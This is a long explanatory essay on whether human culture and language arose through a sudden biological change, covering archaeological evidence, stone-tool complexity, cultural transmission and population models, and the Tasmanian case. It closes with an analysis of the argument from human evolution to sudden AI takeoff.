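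Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, thought the brain itself had changed late. He believed early *Homo sapiens* behaved much like Neanderthals until about 50,000 years ago, when they began to make art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools and spread across Eurasia. Skulls hardly changed at that time, so Klein proposed a mutation that reorganised the brain without altering its outer shape and perhaps made fully modern speech possible.

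Klein's proposed mutation would be a decisive step with a definite date, but fossils could never confirm it. *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, in American Scientist, points out that Neanderthals shared the human version of his candidate gene, *FOXP2*. The San are another difficulty. Their ancestors separated from other populations long before Klein's date, so the mutation would have had to reach them, and every other living population, by later interbreeding.

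The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the archaeological side of the argument in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They showed that blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange were all present in Africa tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, and had appeared one at a time in different places. The change looked sudden in Europe because *Homo sapiens* arrived there from elsewhere with much of its culture already developed. Gabora and Smith believe in a late cognitive transition, but even they accept, in *Exploring the Psychological Basis for Transitions in the Archaeological Record* (2019), that claims of a rapid change depend on the European record and largely leave out the African one.

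Archaeologists have since questioned the gradual account as well. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions, and that many later disappeared. They found neither a complete modern "package" nor a steady build-up across the continent. They think people with similar abilities behaved differently depending on population size and how well their groups were connected, and they see no direct link between the innovations and a change in the brain.

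The philosophers Andra Meneganzin and Adrian Currie (2022) think the search for a package rests on a mistaken assumption, which they call the "Rubicon expectation", that a single line must separate modern people from everyone else. When a Neanderthal site yields beads, a researcher who expects such a line has to explain the beads away or move the line. Meneganzin and Currie are right that a checklist of objects can't define the line. But a scattered record doesn't rule out a threshold in a self-reproducing process. If the multiplier for new skills was slightly above 1 in some populations and slightly below 1 in others, we would expect skills to appear, vanish and reappear.

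### Dating 103 inventions

Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, list 103 inventions of the Old Stone Age, from stone hammers to eyed needles, with the date at which each becomes well established. Sorting their list by period gives a simple test of Klein's date:

| Period | Inventions that first appear | Average per 100,000 years |
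|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 2 million years ago | 11 | 0.8 |
| 2 million to 600,000 years ago | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 300,000 years ago | 18 | 6 |
| 300,000 to 100,000 years ago | 15 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 25 | 50 |
| After 50,000 years ago | 27 | 54 |

The pace of invention rises about twelvefold around 600,000 years ago and almost sevenfold around 100,000 years ago, but it hardly changes at Klein's date. The figures depend on what Colagè and d'Errico chose to count (eight of the last 27 inventions are varieties of art), so small differences are weak evidence. The oldest pictures of recognisable things on the list are only 45,000 years old, which could support Klein, but pictures are a small part of what his mutation was supposed to explain.

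Colagè and d'Errico mainly studied how people passed these inventions on. For each one, they identified the simplest kind of teaching that would have kept it in use. A learner can pick up some skills by watching from nearby. Others require an expert to slow down or exaggerate the movements, and some require an explanation. Colagè and d'Errico scored every invention themselves, then adjusted the scores after consulting one to three specialists on each. Explanation was already in use by 600,000 years ago and became the main method between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago. They found no abrupt change and concluded that the pattern appears incompatible with a single biological change behind modern cognition.

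The gradual pattern in the archaeological record counts against a sudden effect, but the cause could still have been sudden. A single change could have made people better at explaining things, and they could then have taken hundreds of thousands of years to invent anything that needed much explanation.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools are the only objects that span the whole period, and the physics of breaking stone constrained all toolmakers in the same way. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used these tools to look for when the steps for making them became too complicated for one individual to invent. Paige had developed the method in his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022).

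The method counts procedural units, which are distinct kinds of step in making a tool. Paige's list has 33, such as heating the stone or preparing the spot where the next blow will land. A step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it. The flakes that hominins made at Gona in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three steps. The toolmaker held a lump of stone in one hand, hit it with a hard hammer, and turned it to strike another spot.

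Paige and Perreault compared these counts with what individuals can do without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees crack nuts in two steps, one for the hammer and one for the anvil. Chimpanzees in the Congo region use six steps for their brush-tipped termite probes, five to shape the stem and one to repair it. In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, the toolmaker struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no plan for its final shape. The longest recipe had five steps, and some of the stones looked like handaxes. Paige and Perreault's 2024 study also used experiments with people who had never made stone tools.

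These baselines range from one to six steps. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* report the counts for hominins:

| Period | Steps in a recipe | Compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | Within their range |
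| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Mostly within it, sometimes slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Often far above it |

Scientific American gives a still higher count of 19 for a blade from Finland about 10,000 years old. The later recipes include the Levallois technique, in which the toolmaker shapes a stone so that one blow removes a flake of a planned size. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the Neanderthal and modern human lines separated.

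In his thesis, Paige had put the first tools above the baselines at 1.8 million years ago. That date rests on a seven-step recipe from Nyabusosi in Uganda, only one step longer than the recipe for the termite probe. The count for the probe is uncertain because it combines techniques from a whole group, and perhaps no single chimpanzee used all six. Paige treated archaeological sites the same way, so his counts may also combine separate recipes. A difference of one step is therefore weak evidence, and 600,000 years ago is the safer date.

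Uneven numbers of finds are a bigger problem. The thesis had 12 recipes from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after. If complexity had never changed, the longest recipe would still have had about a 79% chance (44 out of 56) of falling in the later group. Medians don't have this bias, and the median doubled from five steps in the early group to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, so the increase in complexity is probably real.

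The date when the longest recipes began to lengthen faster is much less certain. Paige first estimated a 90% range of 740,000 to 40,000 years ago. He then allowed for errors in dating and counting, and thinned out the later sites until they were as sparse as the early ones. This widened the range to between 3.39 million years ago and the present, almost the whole record, though the most likely dates were still within the last million years. The 2024 study used a larger collection of recipes, but early sites remain rare.

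In the thesis, six recipes from Neanderthals and their close relatives had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven from *Homo sapiens* before 12,000 years ago had 7 to 15, with a median of 10. With so few recipes, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the two species were this similar, the change that made long recipes possible either happened before they separated or happened twice, so a mutation found only in *Homo sapiens* can't explain it.

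### Recipes within recipes

Levels of nesting may measure difficulty better than the number of steps, because a long list of unrelated steps can be easier to learn than a short recipe in which one step exists only to prepare for another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* therefore counts levels. Striking a flake involves four levels in the Oldowan, the earliest widespread style of toolmaking, and six in the late Acheulean, a later style known for its handaxes, because the late Acheulean toolmaker first prepares the place to strike. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) found that chimpanzees' tool use had less depth than human toolmaking, and that Acheulean sequences were deeper than Oldowan ones. On some other measures, chimpanzees did not clearly differ from Oldowan toolmakers. These findings fit a series of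 increases better than a single leap at the start of toolmaking.

Claudio Tennie and others who doubt that apes copy techniques also doubt that the first hominin toolmakers did. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) reports that people with no training could reinvent the basic ways of striking sharp flakes. The participants were modern humans, though, and early hominins may have found it harder. Paige cites an experiment in which people learned to make simple flakes more efficiently when someone taught them, especially with words. In response to this kind of argument, *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) argues that a skill can be hard to learn and still be possible to invent alone.

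The length of the tradition also doesn't settle whether hominins handed toolmaking down. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dated African Oldowan sites large enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill. They may have handed it down without a break, but the record would be just as continuous if each generation could easily reinvent it.

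### Recent finds that moved the dates

Several finds published in 2025 and 2026 show that "first" dates are provisional. In 2025 Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues reported 27 tools made from the bones of large animals at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, about 1.5 million years old. Until then, regular production of bone tools seemed to have begun about a million years later. The toolmakers struck flakes off bone much as they did off stone, so they had apparently applied a stoneworking technique to bone.

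In December 2025 a team led by the British Museum reported evidence of fire-making from about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in eastern England. They found heated clay, flint handaxes cracked by heat, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. The previous oldest evidence of making fire, as opposed to using natural fire, was about 50,000 years old. In January 2026 researchers reported two wooden tools about 430,000 years old from Marathousa in Greece, one of which may have been a digging stick.

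All of these objects are older than *Homo sapiens*. They changed the dates by very different amounts, and the largest changes were for behaviour that seldom leaves clear traces. One older find can therefore refute a proposal that the decisive step came late, but this kind of evidence cannot refute a proposed early step, which makes an early step harder to test.

### Preservation, excavation and population

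Much of the apparent increase in invention could reflect which objects survived. Paige notes that the oldest wooden spears come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe, where there was too little oxygen for wood to rot. African hominins may have made spears much earlier that did not survive. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have belonged to a cumulative culture older than 600,000 years. Paige and Perreault also allow for earlier cumulative culture in foraging or social life, according to Courthouse News (2024).

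Colagè and d'Errico tested whether inventions that preserve badly have later first dates, and found almost no relationship. This is reassuring about the order of the inventions on their list, but the test can't detect an invention that left no trace. Some of their dates also can't come from surviving examples, such as 3.3 million years ago for simple wooden tools like those of chimpanzees and 70,000 years ago for counting aloud. They cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who found that better preservation doesn't explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago. That finding gives Klein's supporters some support, although an increase in symbolic objects doesn't show that people had only just become able to make them.

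Uneven excavation adds to the problem. Archaeologists have dug in Europe for longer and more intensively than in most of Africa, so the earliest examples of an African invention are more likely to be undiscovered. Research groups also describe their finds differently. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a 2025 study of the site of Jaljulia in Israel, attributes some of the apparent variation between sites to the use of different terms for the same kinds of stone.

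Unlike the other two, population size could explain a real change in behaviour. A small, isolated group can lose a skill when its few experts die, while a large or well-connected one has more experts and more ideas to combine. An equation linking population size to skill formalises this effect. *The origins of human cumulative culture* attributes the rise of our species partly to the recombination of innovations from separate but connected populations. On this account, culture could begin to develop rapidly without any change in the brain. The explanation fits the way innovations appeared and disappeared in Africa, but we have only rough estimates of how many people lived in any region at the time. A larger population also leaves more objects behind, so invention would seem to speed up even if people were no more inventive than before.

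### Testing the proposed dates

Because every trace can be late, the record tests late dates better than early ones:

| Proposed change | Proposed date | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's mutation | About 50,000 years ago | Most of the expected behaviour is older, and much of it is African |
| Merge | 300,000 to 200,000 years ago | Ornaments from about 140,000 years ago |
| Shared intentionality | Well established by 400,000 years ago | Recipes that probably needed teaching from about 600,000 |
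| Cumulative culture | About 2 million years ago | Recipes slightly above the baselines at 1.8 million years ago, clearly above them after 600,000 |

Klein's date fits the archaeological record worst. Henrich's date for cumulative culture fits only if there was a long lag. Hominins would have crossed his threshold 2 million years ago and then made tools of roughly ape-level complexity for another 1.4 million years, the slowest period in the list of inventions. A multiplier barely above 1 could explain this, as could early progress in something other than stone tools, such as finding and preparing food. The simpler explanation is that cumulative culture became important later than Henrich thinks.

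The shared intentionality theory fits the dates fairly well. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make tools that are hard to learn to make by watching, such as spears with stone points fixed to wooden shafts. Such tools are evidence of teaching, though, and only indirectly of joint attention.

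Dating language requires another inference. Paige cites evidence that people today need over a hundred hours of practice, along with spoken instruction, to match the handaxes from Boxgrove in England, which are about 500,000 years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) adds that making Acheulean tools activates brain regions involved in language. But the people in these experiments grew up talking, and may use words for a task that a hominin could have learned by demonstration. Colagè and d'Errico think that by 600,000 years ago hominins could have explained things with a combination of gestures and simple speech, and they place the crucial period for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. That is later than Berwick and Chomsky's date for Merge, as we would expect if Merge came first. The ornaments from 140,000 years ago also shorten the gap between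 Merge and the first symbolic objects to as little as 60,000 years.

Such objects are hard to use as evidence for Merge because Neanderthals may have made them too. According to American Scientist, the archaeologists João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico link pigments, beads and burials with Neanderthals. If making symbols requires Merge, Neanderthals probably had it, which would most likely put its origin before their line separated from ours, well over 300,000 years ago. If it doesn't, the beads of early *Homo sapiens* aren't evidence of when Merge appeared.

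## Mathematical models of sudden change

Several theories of human origins require a small change to have a very large effect. A mathematical model can show what would follow from a small change in how accurately one hominin copied another or in how many learners a toolmaker had, neither of which can be determined from stone tools.

### Copying accuracy

Suppose everyone who knows a skill passes it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability *f*. This is the transmission fidelity. The first learner acquires the skill with probability *f*, the second with probability *f*², and so on. Counting the inventor, the average number of people who ever know it is

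1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*)

A tradition lasts an average of 10 transmissions at a fidelity of 0.90 and 20 at 0.95, counting the one that fails. This increase of five percentage points doubles the tradition's average life because it halves the error rate.

The formula has no threshold because the average life rises ever more steeply but never jumps. A threshold appears when each person has more than one learner. With two learners, the multiplier is 2*f*, which exceeds 1 when *f* exceeds 0.5. At or below that level, the skill is certain to die out eventually. Above it, the chance that the skill never dies out is 1 − ((1 − *f*)/*f*)², provided there are always new people to teach.

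| Fidelity *f* | One learner each: average life | Two learners each: chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 transmissions | 0% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 99.7% |

Most skills have several steps, and longer ones are harder to copy. If a learner gets each step right with probability *a*, and one mistake ruins the result, a skill with *k* steps has a fidelity of *aᵏ*. If each skilled person had two learners, people could sustain skills of up to 6 steps at *a* = 0.90, 13 steps at 0.95, and 68 at 0.99. Each skill therefore has its own threshold, and a gradual improvement in copying would make skills possible one after another, with the longest last. This pattern resembles the slow lengthening of stone-tool recipes more than a single burst of invention.

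### Adding invention and combination

A skill that survives doesn't necessarily improve. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups that could also create new skills. Each group started with two of ten basic skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one, or lost one. A higher chance of loss represented lower transmission fidelity, and groups tended to lose their less useful skills first.

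When the probability of a loss was above 0.5, groups sometimes had no culture left. A little culture built up at 0.5, and far more at 0.4. In separate analyses, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, the combination rate 30%, and the modification rate 10%. The rate of inventing basic skills had no significant effect.

The position of the threshold follows from how skills are added and removed in the simulation. Each step removes a skill with probability *r* and adds one with probability at most 1 − *r*, so the average change in the number of skills is at most 1 − 2*r* per step. At *r* = 0.6 the collection shrinks, while at *r* = 0.4 it can grow by 0.2 skills per step, or 1,000 over the whole simulation. Greater creativity would have the same effect as better copying, because the four probabilities must add up to 1.

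Lewis and Laland anticipated this objection and ran further simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. But invention had little chance to matter in the model, since there were only ten basic skills to find and nobody could invent a complex one from scratch. Lewis and Laland note that nobody has measured the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, so we can't say which side of the threshold any real species is on.

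Laboratory experiments give the theory some support. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, people who pass designs or solutions along a chain are more likely to improve them if they can teach or talk. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes a basket-making experiment in which chains of people who copied with fairly low fidelity improved their baskets' performance as much as chains with teaching did, although teaching made the baskets more robust. People can apparently repair a poor copy if they can work out how the object works, so fidelity probably matters most for skills that learners don't understand.

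### When culture grows exponentially

Lewis and Laland cite a 2008 model by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, who explained the exponential growth of human culture by assuming that people create more when they have more to build on. A simple equation captures the idea. Let *x* be the number of cultural items in a group, *a* the number people invent from scratch each generation, *b* the number of new items that each existing item inspires, and *c* the fraction that people forget. Then the change in one generation is

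Δ*x* = *a* + (*b* − *c*)*x*

If *b* is less than *c*, culture grows until it reaches *a*/(*c* − *b*) and then stops. If *b* is greater than *c*, it grows exponentially. The table starts from nothing, with one invention per generation (*a* = 1) and 10% of items forgotten (*c* = 0.10):

| New items inspired by each old one (*b*) | Items after 100 generations | Items after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
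| 0.09 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.11 | 170 | 2.1 million |

After 100 generations, or 2,500 years, the richest culture has less than three times as many items as the poorest. After 25,000 years, it has about 21,000 times as many. Someone who visited all three cultures early on would have little reason to think that one of them had crossed a threshold. People ask whether results in AI research inspire further results fast enough to cross a similar threshold.

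The kind of creativity also matters. Lewis and Laland compared groups with the same loss rate of 0.4, assuming that events happen more often when there are more skills. The number of skills levelled off in groups that mostly invented basic skills, but grew exponentially in groups that mostly combined and modified existing ones.

None of this explains how a species with little culture gets started. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, when individuals already learned from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When individuals began by learning mostly alone, the threshold was close to 100%. The simulations may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also suggests that accurate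 copying may need stricter conditions to evolve than social learning in general, which could explain why many animals learn socially but few accumulate culture. If these models are roughly right, the simple traditions of apes matter a great deal, because a species that already copies a little has a much lower threshold to cross.

### The number of learners

A group can also cross a threshold without any change in how well its members copy. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The model uses two numbers to describe a skill:

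- α is the copying loss, the amount by which the most common result falls short of the expert's skill.
- β is the spread of the learners' results.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In such a distribution, the best of *N* people is better than the average by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The learners' average result is below the expert's by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant. It appears because the lucky few pull the average above the most common result.) The change in average skill per generation is the expert's lead minus the learners' shortfall:

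Δ*z* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves when this is positive and declines when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical number of learners, *N*\*:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a fairly easy skill with α/β = 5, the critical number of learners is about 83. For a harder one with α/β = 8, it is about 1,670, so a 60% increase in the ratio raises the number of learners needed twentyfold.

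Inaccurate copying has two opposite effects in this model: a larger α makes decline more likely, while a larger β makes improvement more likely, because when mistakes vary more, more of them turn out to be improvements. If everyone copied perfectly, both would be zero and nothing would improve. This is consistent with Lewis and Laland's model, in which groups improve through separate acts of modification and combination.

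The model gives a sharp boundary between progress and decline, but it doesn't produce explosive growth. If *N* stays the same, average skill rises by the same amount every generation, and doubling *N* adds only 0.69β to that amount. Growth would accelerate sharply only if better skills supported a larger population or made learning easier. Henrich allows for such feedback but doesn't include it in the equation.

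### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain a puzzle in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 3,000 years later, and then bone tools disappeared.

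Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He left out children and older people and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave him about 800 learners for each skill. If we suppose that there were 4,000 learners before the island was cut off, and set β to 1, the equation gives:

| Skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
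| Easier (α/β = 5) | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Harder (α/β = 8) | +0.9 | −0.7 |

So the same isolation could ruin a difficult craft but only slow the improvement of a simpler one. This fits Henrich's reading of the evidence, in which some Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools vanished. He argues that the cold can't explain the losses, because the people of Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes in a similar climate. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with the South American mainland. Henrich also suggests that group size, rather than ability, could explain differences between Neanderthal technology and ours.

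In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticize both the model and the example. They point out that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best expert available. In their simulations, population size had no effect if everyone copied a parent or followed the majority. A group could also make up for a shortage of talent by practising more.

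Vaesen and colleagues write that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation of cultural complexity, and six of them found no effect of population size.

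Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best expert a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, Henrich's equation becomes

Δ*z* = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

A small *p* slows the change but does not alter the critical population. Population stops mattering only when *p* is exactly zero. They also cite evidence that people learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful, as Aka foragers in central Africa copy great hunters.

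The reply is weaker than it looks because its equation gives no change when *p* is zero, so it must assume that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, and the spread of skill stays the same, the change is −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*). When *p* is one half, the critical population for the easier skill then rises from 83 to about 6,900. Differences between families would increase the spread and lower this figure. Still, how people choose whom to copy could greatly affect the threshold, as Vaesen and colleagues argued.

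Henrich and his colleagues have a better answer to the negative studies. Their theory concerns everyone who shares information, but the studies counted the members of separate groups, which were often in close contact. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because contact with neighbours can always be used to explain a small group's complex tools. Henrich and his colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper. Experiments have found that larger groups and partly connected ones are better at accumulating improvements, so the mechanism is probably real, but Tasmania is a much less certain example of it than its fame suggests.

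### One large mutation or several smaller ones

Berwick and Chomsky have argued that the time available for language to evolve was too short for more than one important mutation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, Bart de Boer and colleagues tested this argument by separating the chance that a mutation arises from the chance that it then spreads to everyone.

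They measured the size of a mutation by its effect on reproduction. A carrier has 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other people, so *s* = 1 means twice as many. In all but very small populations, the chance that a single new mutation spreads to everyone is about

1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

Most beneficial mutations disappear by accident while they are still rare, and a larger advantage makes this less likely. But large advantages are also less common to begin with. De Boer and colleagues assumed that the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). The two formulas give:

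| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading once it exists | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1 | 49% | 1 in 11 trillion |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10%, but it is about 500 billion times rarer. The researchers also simulated populations of 1,500 that accumulated mutations until their total advantage reached 1. One mutation was almost never enough, and populations typically took a fairly small number of steps. Almost every simulation included at least one step with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4.

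The time required isn't a reason to favour a single mutation either. Smaller mutations take longer to spread, but several can spread at once, and if one is lost, another with a similar effect may arise later.

The number 30 is the weakest part of the calculation. De Boer and colleagues based it on a small set of virus experiments, because nobody has comparable data for humans. Those experiments gave values between 37 and 53, and they chose 30 to avoid an unfair bias against large mutations. If the right number for humans were 10, about 1 beneficial mutation in 22,000 would double reproduction, which is rare but far from impossible.

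Their final comparison also omits a problem for gradual theories based on communication. A mutation that helps someone talk is little use until others have it too, and de Boer and colleagues show that this greatly reduces its chance of spreading. Chomsky avoids the problem by assuming that Merge first helped private thought.

The calculation measures how many extra children a mutation gave its carriers, not how much it changed their minds. One mutation could have produced the whole of Merge but at first given its carriers only 10% more offspring, because they had few words to combine. Under the same assumptions, 1 in 20 beneficial mutations has an advantage that large. De Boer and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a single mutation with an enormous immediate benefit, but much less against one that became important later. Their work does refute the claim that one mutation must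 be the answer because there was no time for more.

### Whether half a Merge is possible

Berwick and Chomsky's other argument for a single step, that Merge can't exist in part, doesn't depend on timing. Martins and Boeckx think it confuses two levels of description. Merge describes what the brain computes, but evolution changes genes and tissue, and a computation that takes one line to write down may need many changes to both. They ask whether anyone would infer from the absence of "half-counting" that the ability to count came from a single mutation.

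They support their two-step alternative by comparing the memory that two sentence patterns require. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", *dog* goes with *chased* and *cat* with *escaped*, so one pair is nested inside the other. Swiss German allows a sentence with roughly the word order "we Hans the house helped paint", where *Hans* goes with *helped* and *house* with *paint*, so the links cross. Crossed links require more memory than nested ones in a standard ranking of grammars that Chomsky himself devised in the 1950s. On their account, people could produce nested links by joining separate items, but could produce crossed links only once they could reuse an item from inside a phrase.

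Berwick and Chomsky answer that the ranking applies to strings of words in a fixed order, while Merge builds sets that have no order. They add that reusing an item also produces nested links in ordinary questions such as "where are you going". Reusing an item may even be easier than joining separate items, because the speaker has to search only one phrase instead of the whole vocabulary. These replies seriously weaken the case for the particular two-step route.

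Mathematical models of sudden change don't rescue the argument that a single mutation produced Merge, because even Berwick and Chomsky accept that a simple operation can have a complicated history. Linguists also disagree about whether Merge is a single operation. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* argues that joining items in pairs, doing so without limit, and moving them around are separate properties grouped under one name. Even if Merge is indivisible, the memory it depends on could have grown gradually.

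### Memories that trigger one another

In *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture*, Gabora and Steel (2017) model mathematically how thought could have changed abruptly as brains grew. They adapt a theory of the origin of life in which molecules help one another form. When there are enough kinds of molecule, some of them form a set that can sustain itself. In the version for minds, memories replace molecules, and one memory reminding a person of another replaces a chemical reaction.

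In this model, the self-prompted recall that Gabora and Smith describe begins when memories have enough links for a train of thought to continue without outside help.

The simplest network of this kind shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose any two memories have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being linked. With 500 memories, each has about half a link on average, and the network consists of small fragments. With 1,500 memories, there are about nine times as many possible pairs, so each memory has about 1.5 links on average, and about 58% of the memories belong to one connected cluster. The cluster starts to form when the average passes one link per memory.

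Random networks are known to become connected suddenly, so the mechanism is plausible, but it's less clear that it describes early *Homo*. Nobody knows how likely one memory was to evoke another in a hominin or any other ape, and chimpanzees may already be past the threshold. Gabora and Steel also expect that a mind that makes associations too easily would risk becoming unstable.

### Language as a bottleneck

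The models so far help explain how a threshold could be crossed, but Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that language was extremely hard to reach. They propose that we see no sign of other technological societies in the universe because evolution has to pass through two bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language.

In both cases a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes specify the molecules that read genes. Similarly, a word means nothing until listeners understand it, and they can't learn to understand it unless someone uses it. If *C* is the code and *I* the interpreter, each depends on the other:

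*I* = *f*(*C*) and *C* = *g*(*I*)

Here *f* stands for how the code specifies its interpreter (not the fidelity from earlier), and *g* for how the interpreter helps to preserve and reproduce the code. A population crosses the bottleneck when it reaches a stable pair that satisfies both equations. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that the route there resembles a narrow ridge. A population that stays on the ridge makes progress, but a small disturbance to either side carries it away, perhaps into a stable way of life without language.

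They present this as a conjecture and cite a rival proposal by Mills and colleagues, in which complex life had to wait for suitable conditions on Earth and no step was especially unlikely. A population could also have passed through the bottleneck gradually, through thousands of small improvements to both words and understanding, rather than in one decisive step. Language would then be rare among species without having arisen suddenly in ours.

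### What a model can establish

Each of these models shows that a mechanism could work if its assumptions hold, but not that it did work in our ancestors. Better copying, more learners, a greater tendency to build on old ideas and a more connected memory could each produce a long period of slow change followed by rapid growth, so an archaeologist who found that pattern couldn't tell from its shape which of them was responsible.

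Models can more decisively refute claims that something is impossible or inevitable. Exponential growth doesn't require an equally sudden change in the brain, and a short period of change doesn't require a single mutation. To go further, researchers need measurements. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β by having people learn to make real tools. The same kind of experiment could measure how often apes and people copy each step of a task correctly, which would show whether the difference between them is near a threshold.

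## The argument from human evolution to sudden AI progress

In models of human evolution, a small change in copying, memory or group size can have a huge effect, and something similar may have happened to our ancestors. Some AI researchers expect it to happen again with machines. They are concerned with takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it.

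People usually make the argument from human evolution in a few sentences. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The last common ancestor was about as capable as a living chimpanzee.
2. The biological change that followed on the human line was small and, by evolutionary standards, quick.
3. The resulting gain in what humans could do was vast.
4. The gain came mainly from better individual minds.
5. AI development shares whatever caused the gain.

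The conclusion is that a modest improvement in AI will at some point also bring a vast and sudden gain.

### How small, how quick and how vast

The first premise is fairly safe. The ancestor probably had the mental abilities that all great apes share, even if its body did not resemble a chimpanzee's.

Whether human intelligence evolved quickly depends on the timescale we compare it with. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the history of animals, which began about 500 million years ago, with the history of AI, which began in 1955. On this scale, the 7 million years he allows for human evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and other starting points give very different answers. Human evolution corresponds to about six weeks if we start from the first life on Earth, some 4 billion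 years ago, and to 14 years if we start from the first monkeys and apes, 35 million years ago.

Whether the third premise is true depends on which abilities are measured. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that evolution selected for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. It's unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins. Humans are vastly better at science and industry, but those gains came long after the quick biological change, when the brain had already stopped growing. This delay weakens the case for expecting an AI system's power to jump as soon as its design improves. A supporter of the argument can reply that the delay was cultural, and that machines may not need thousands of years to develop a culture.

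### Yudkowsky on the returns to brain tissue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI takeoff on a blog in 2008. Alexander recalls that Hanson expected a gradual change, like the farming and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky thought AI could go from roughly human to far beyond it in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained more fully what he thought human evolution implied.

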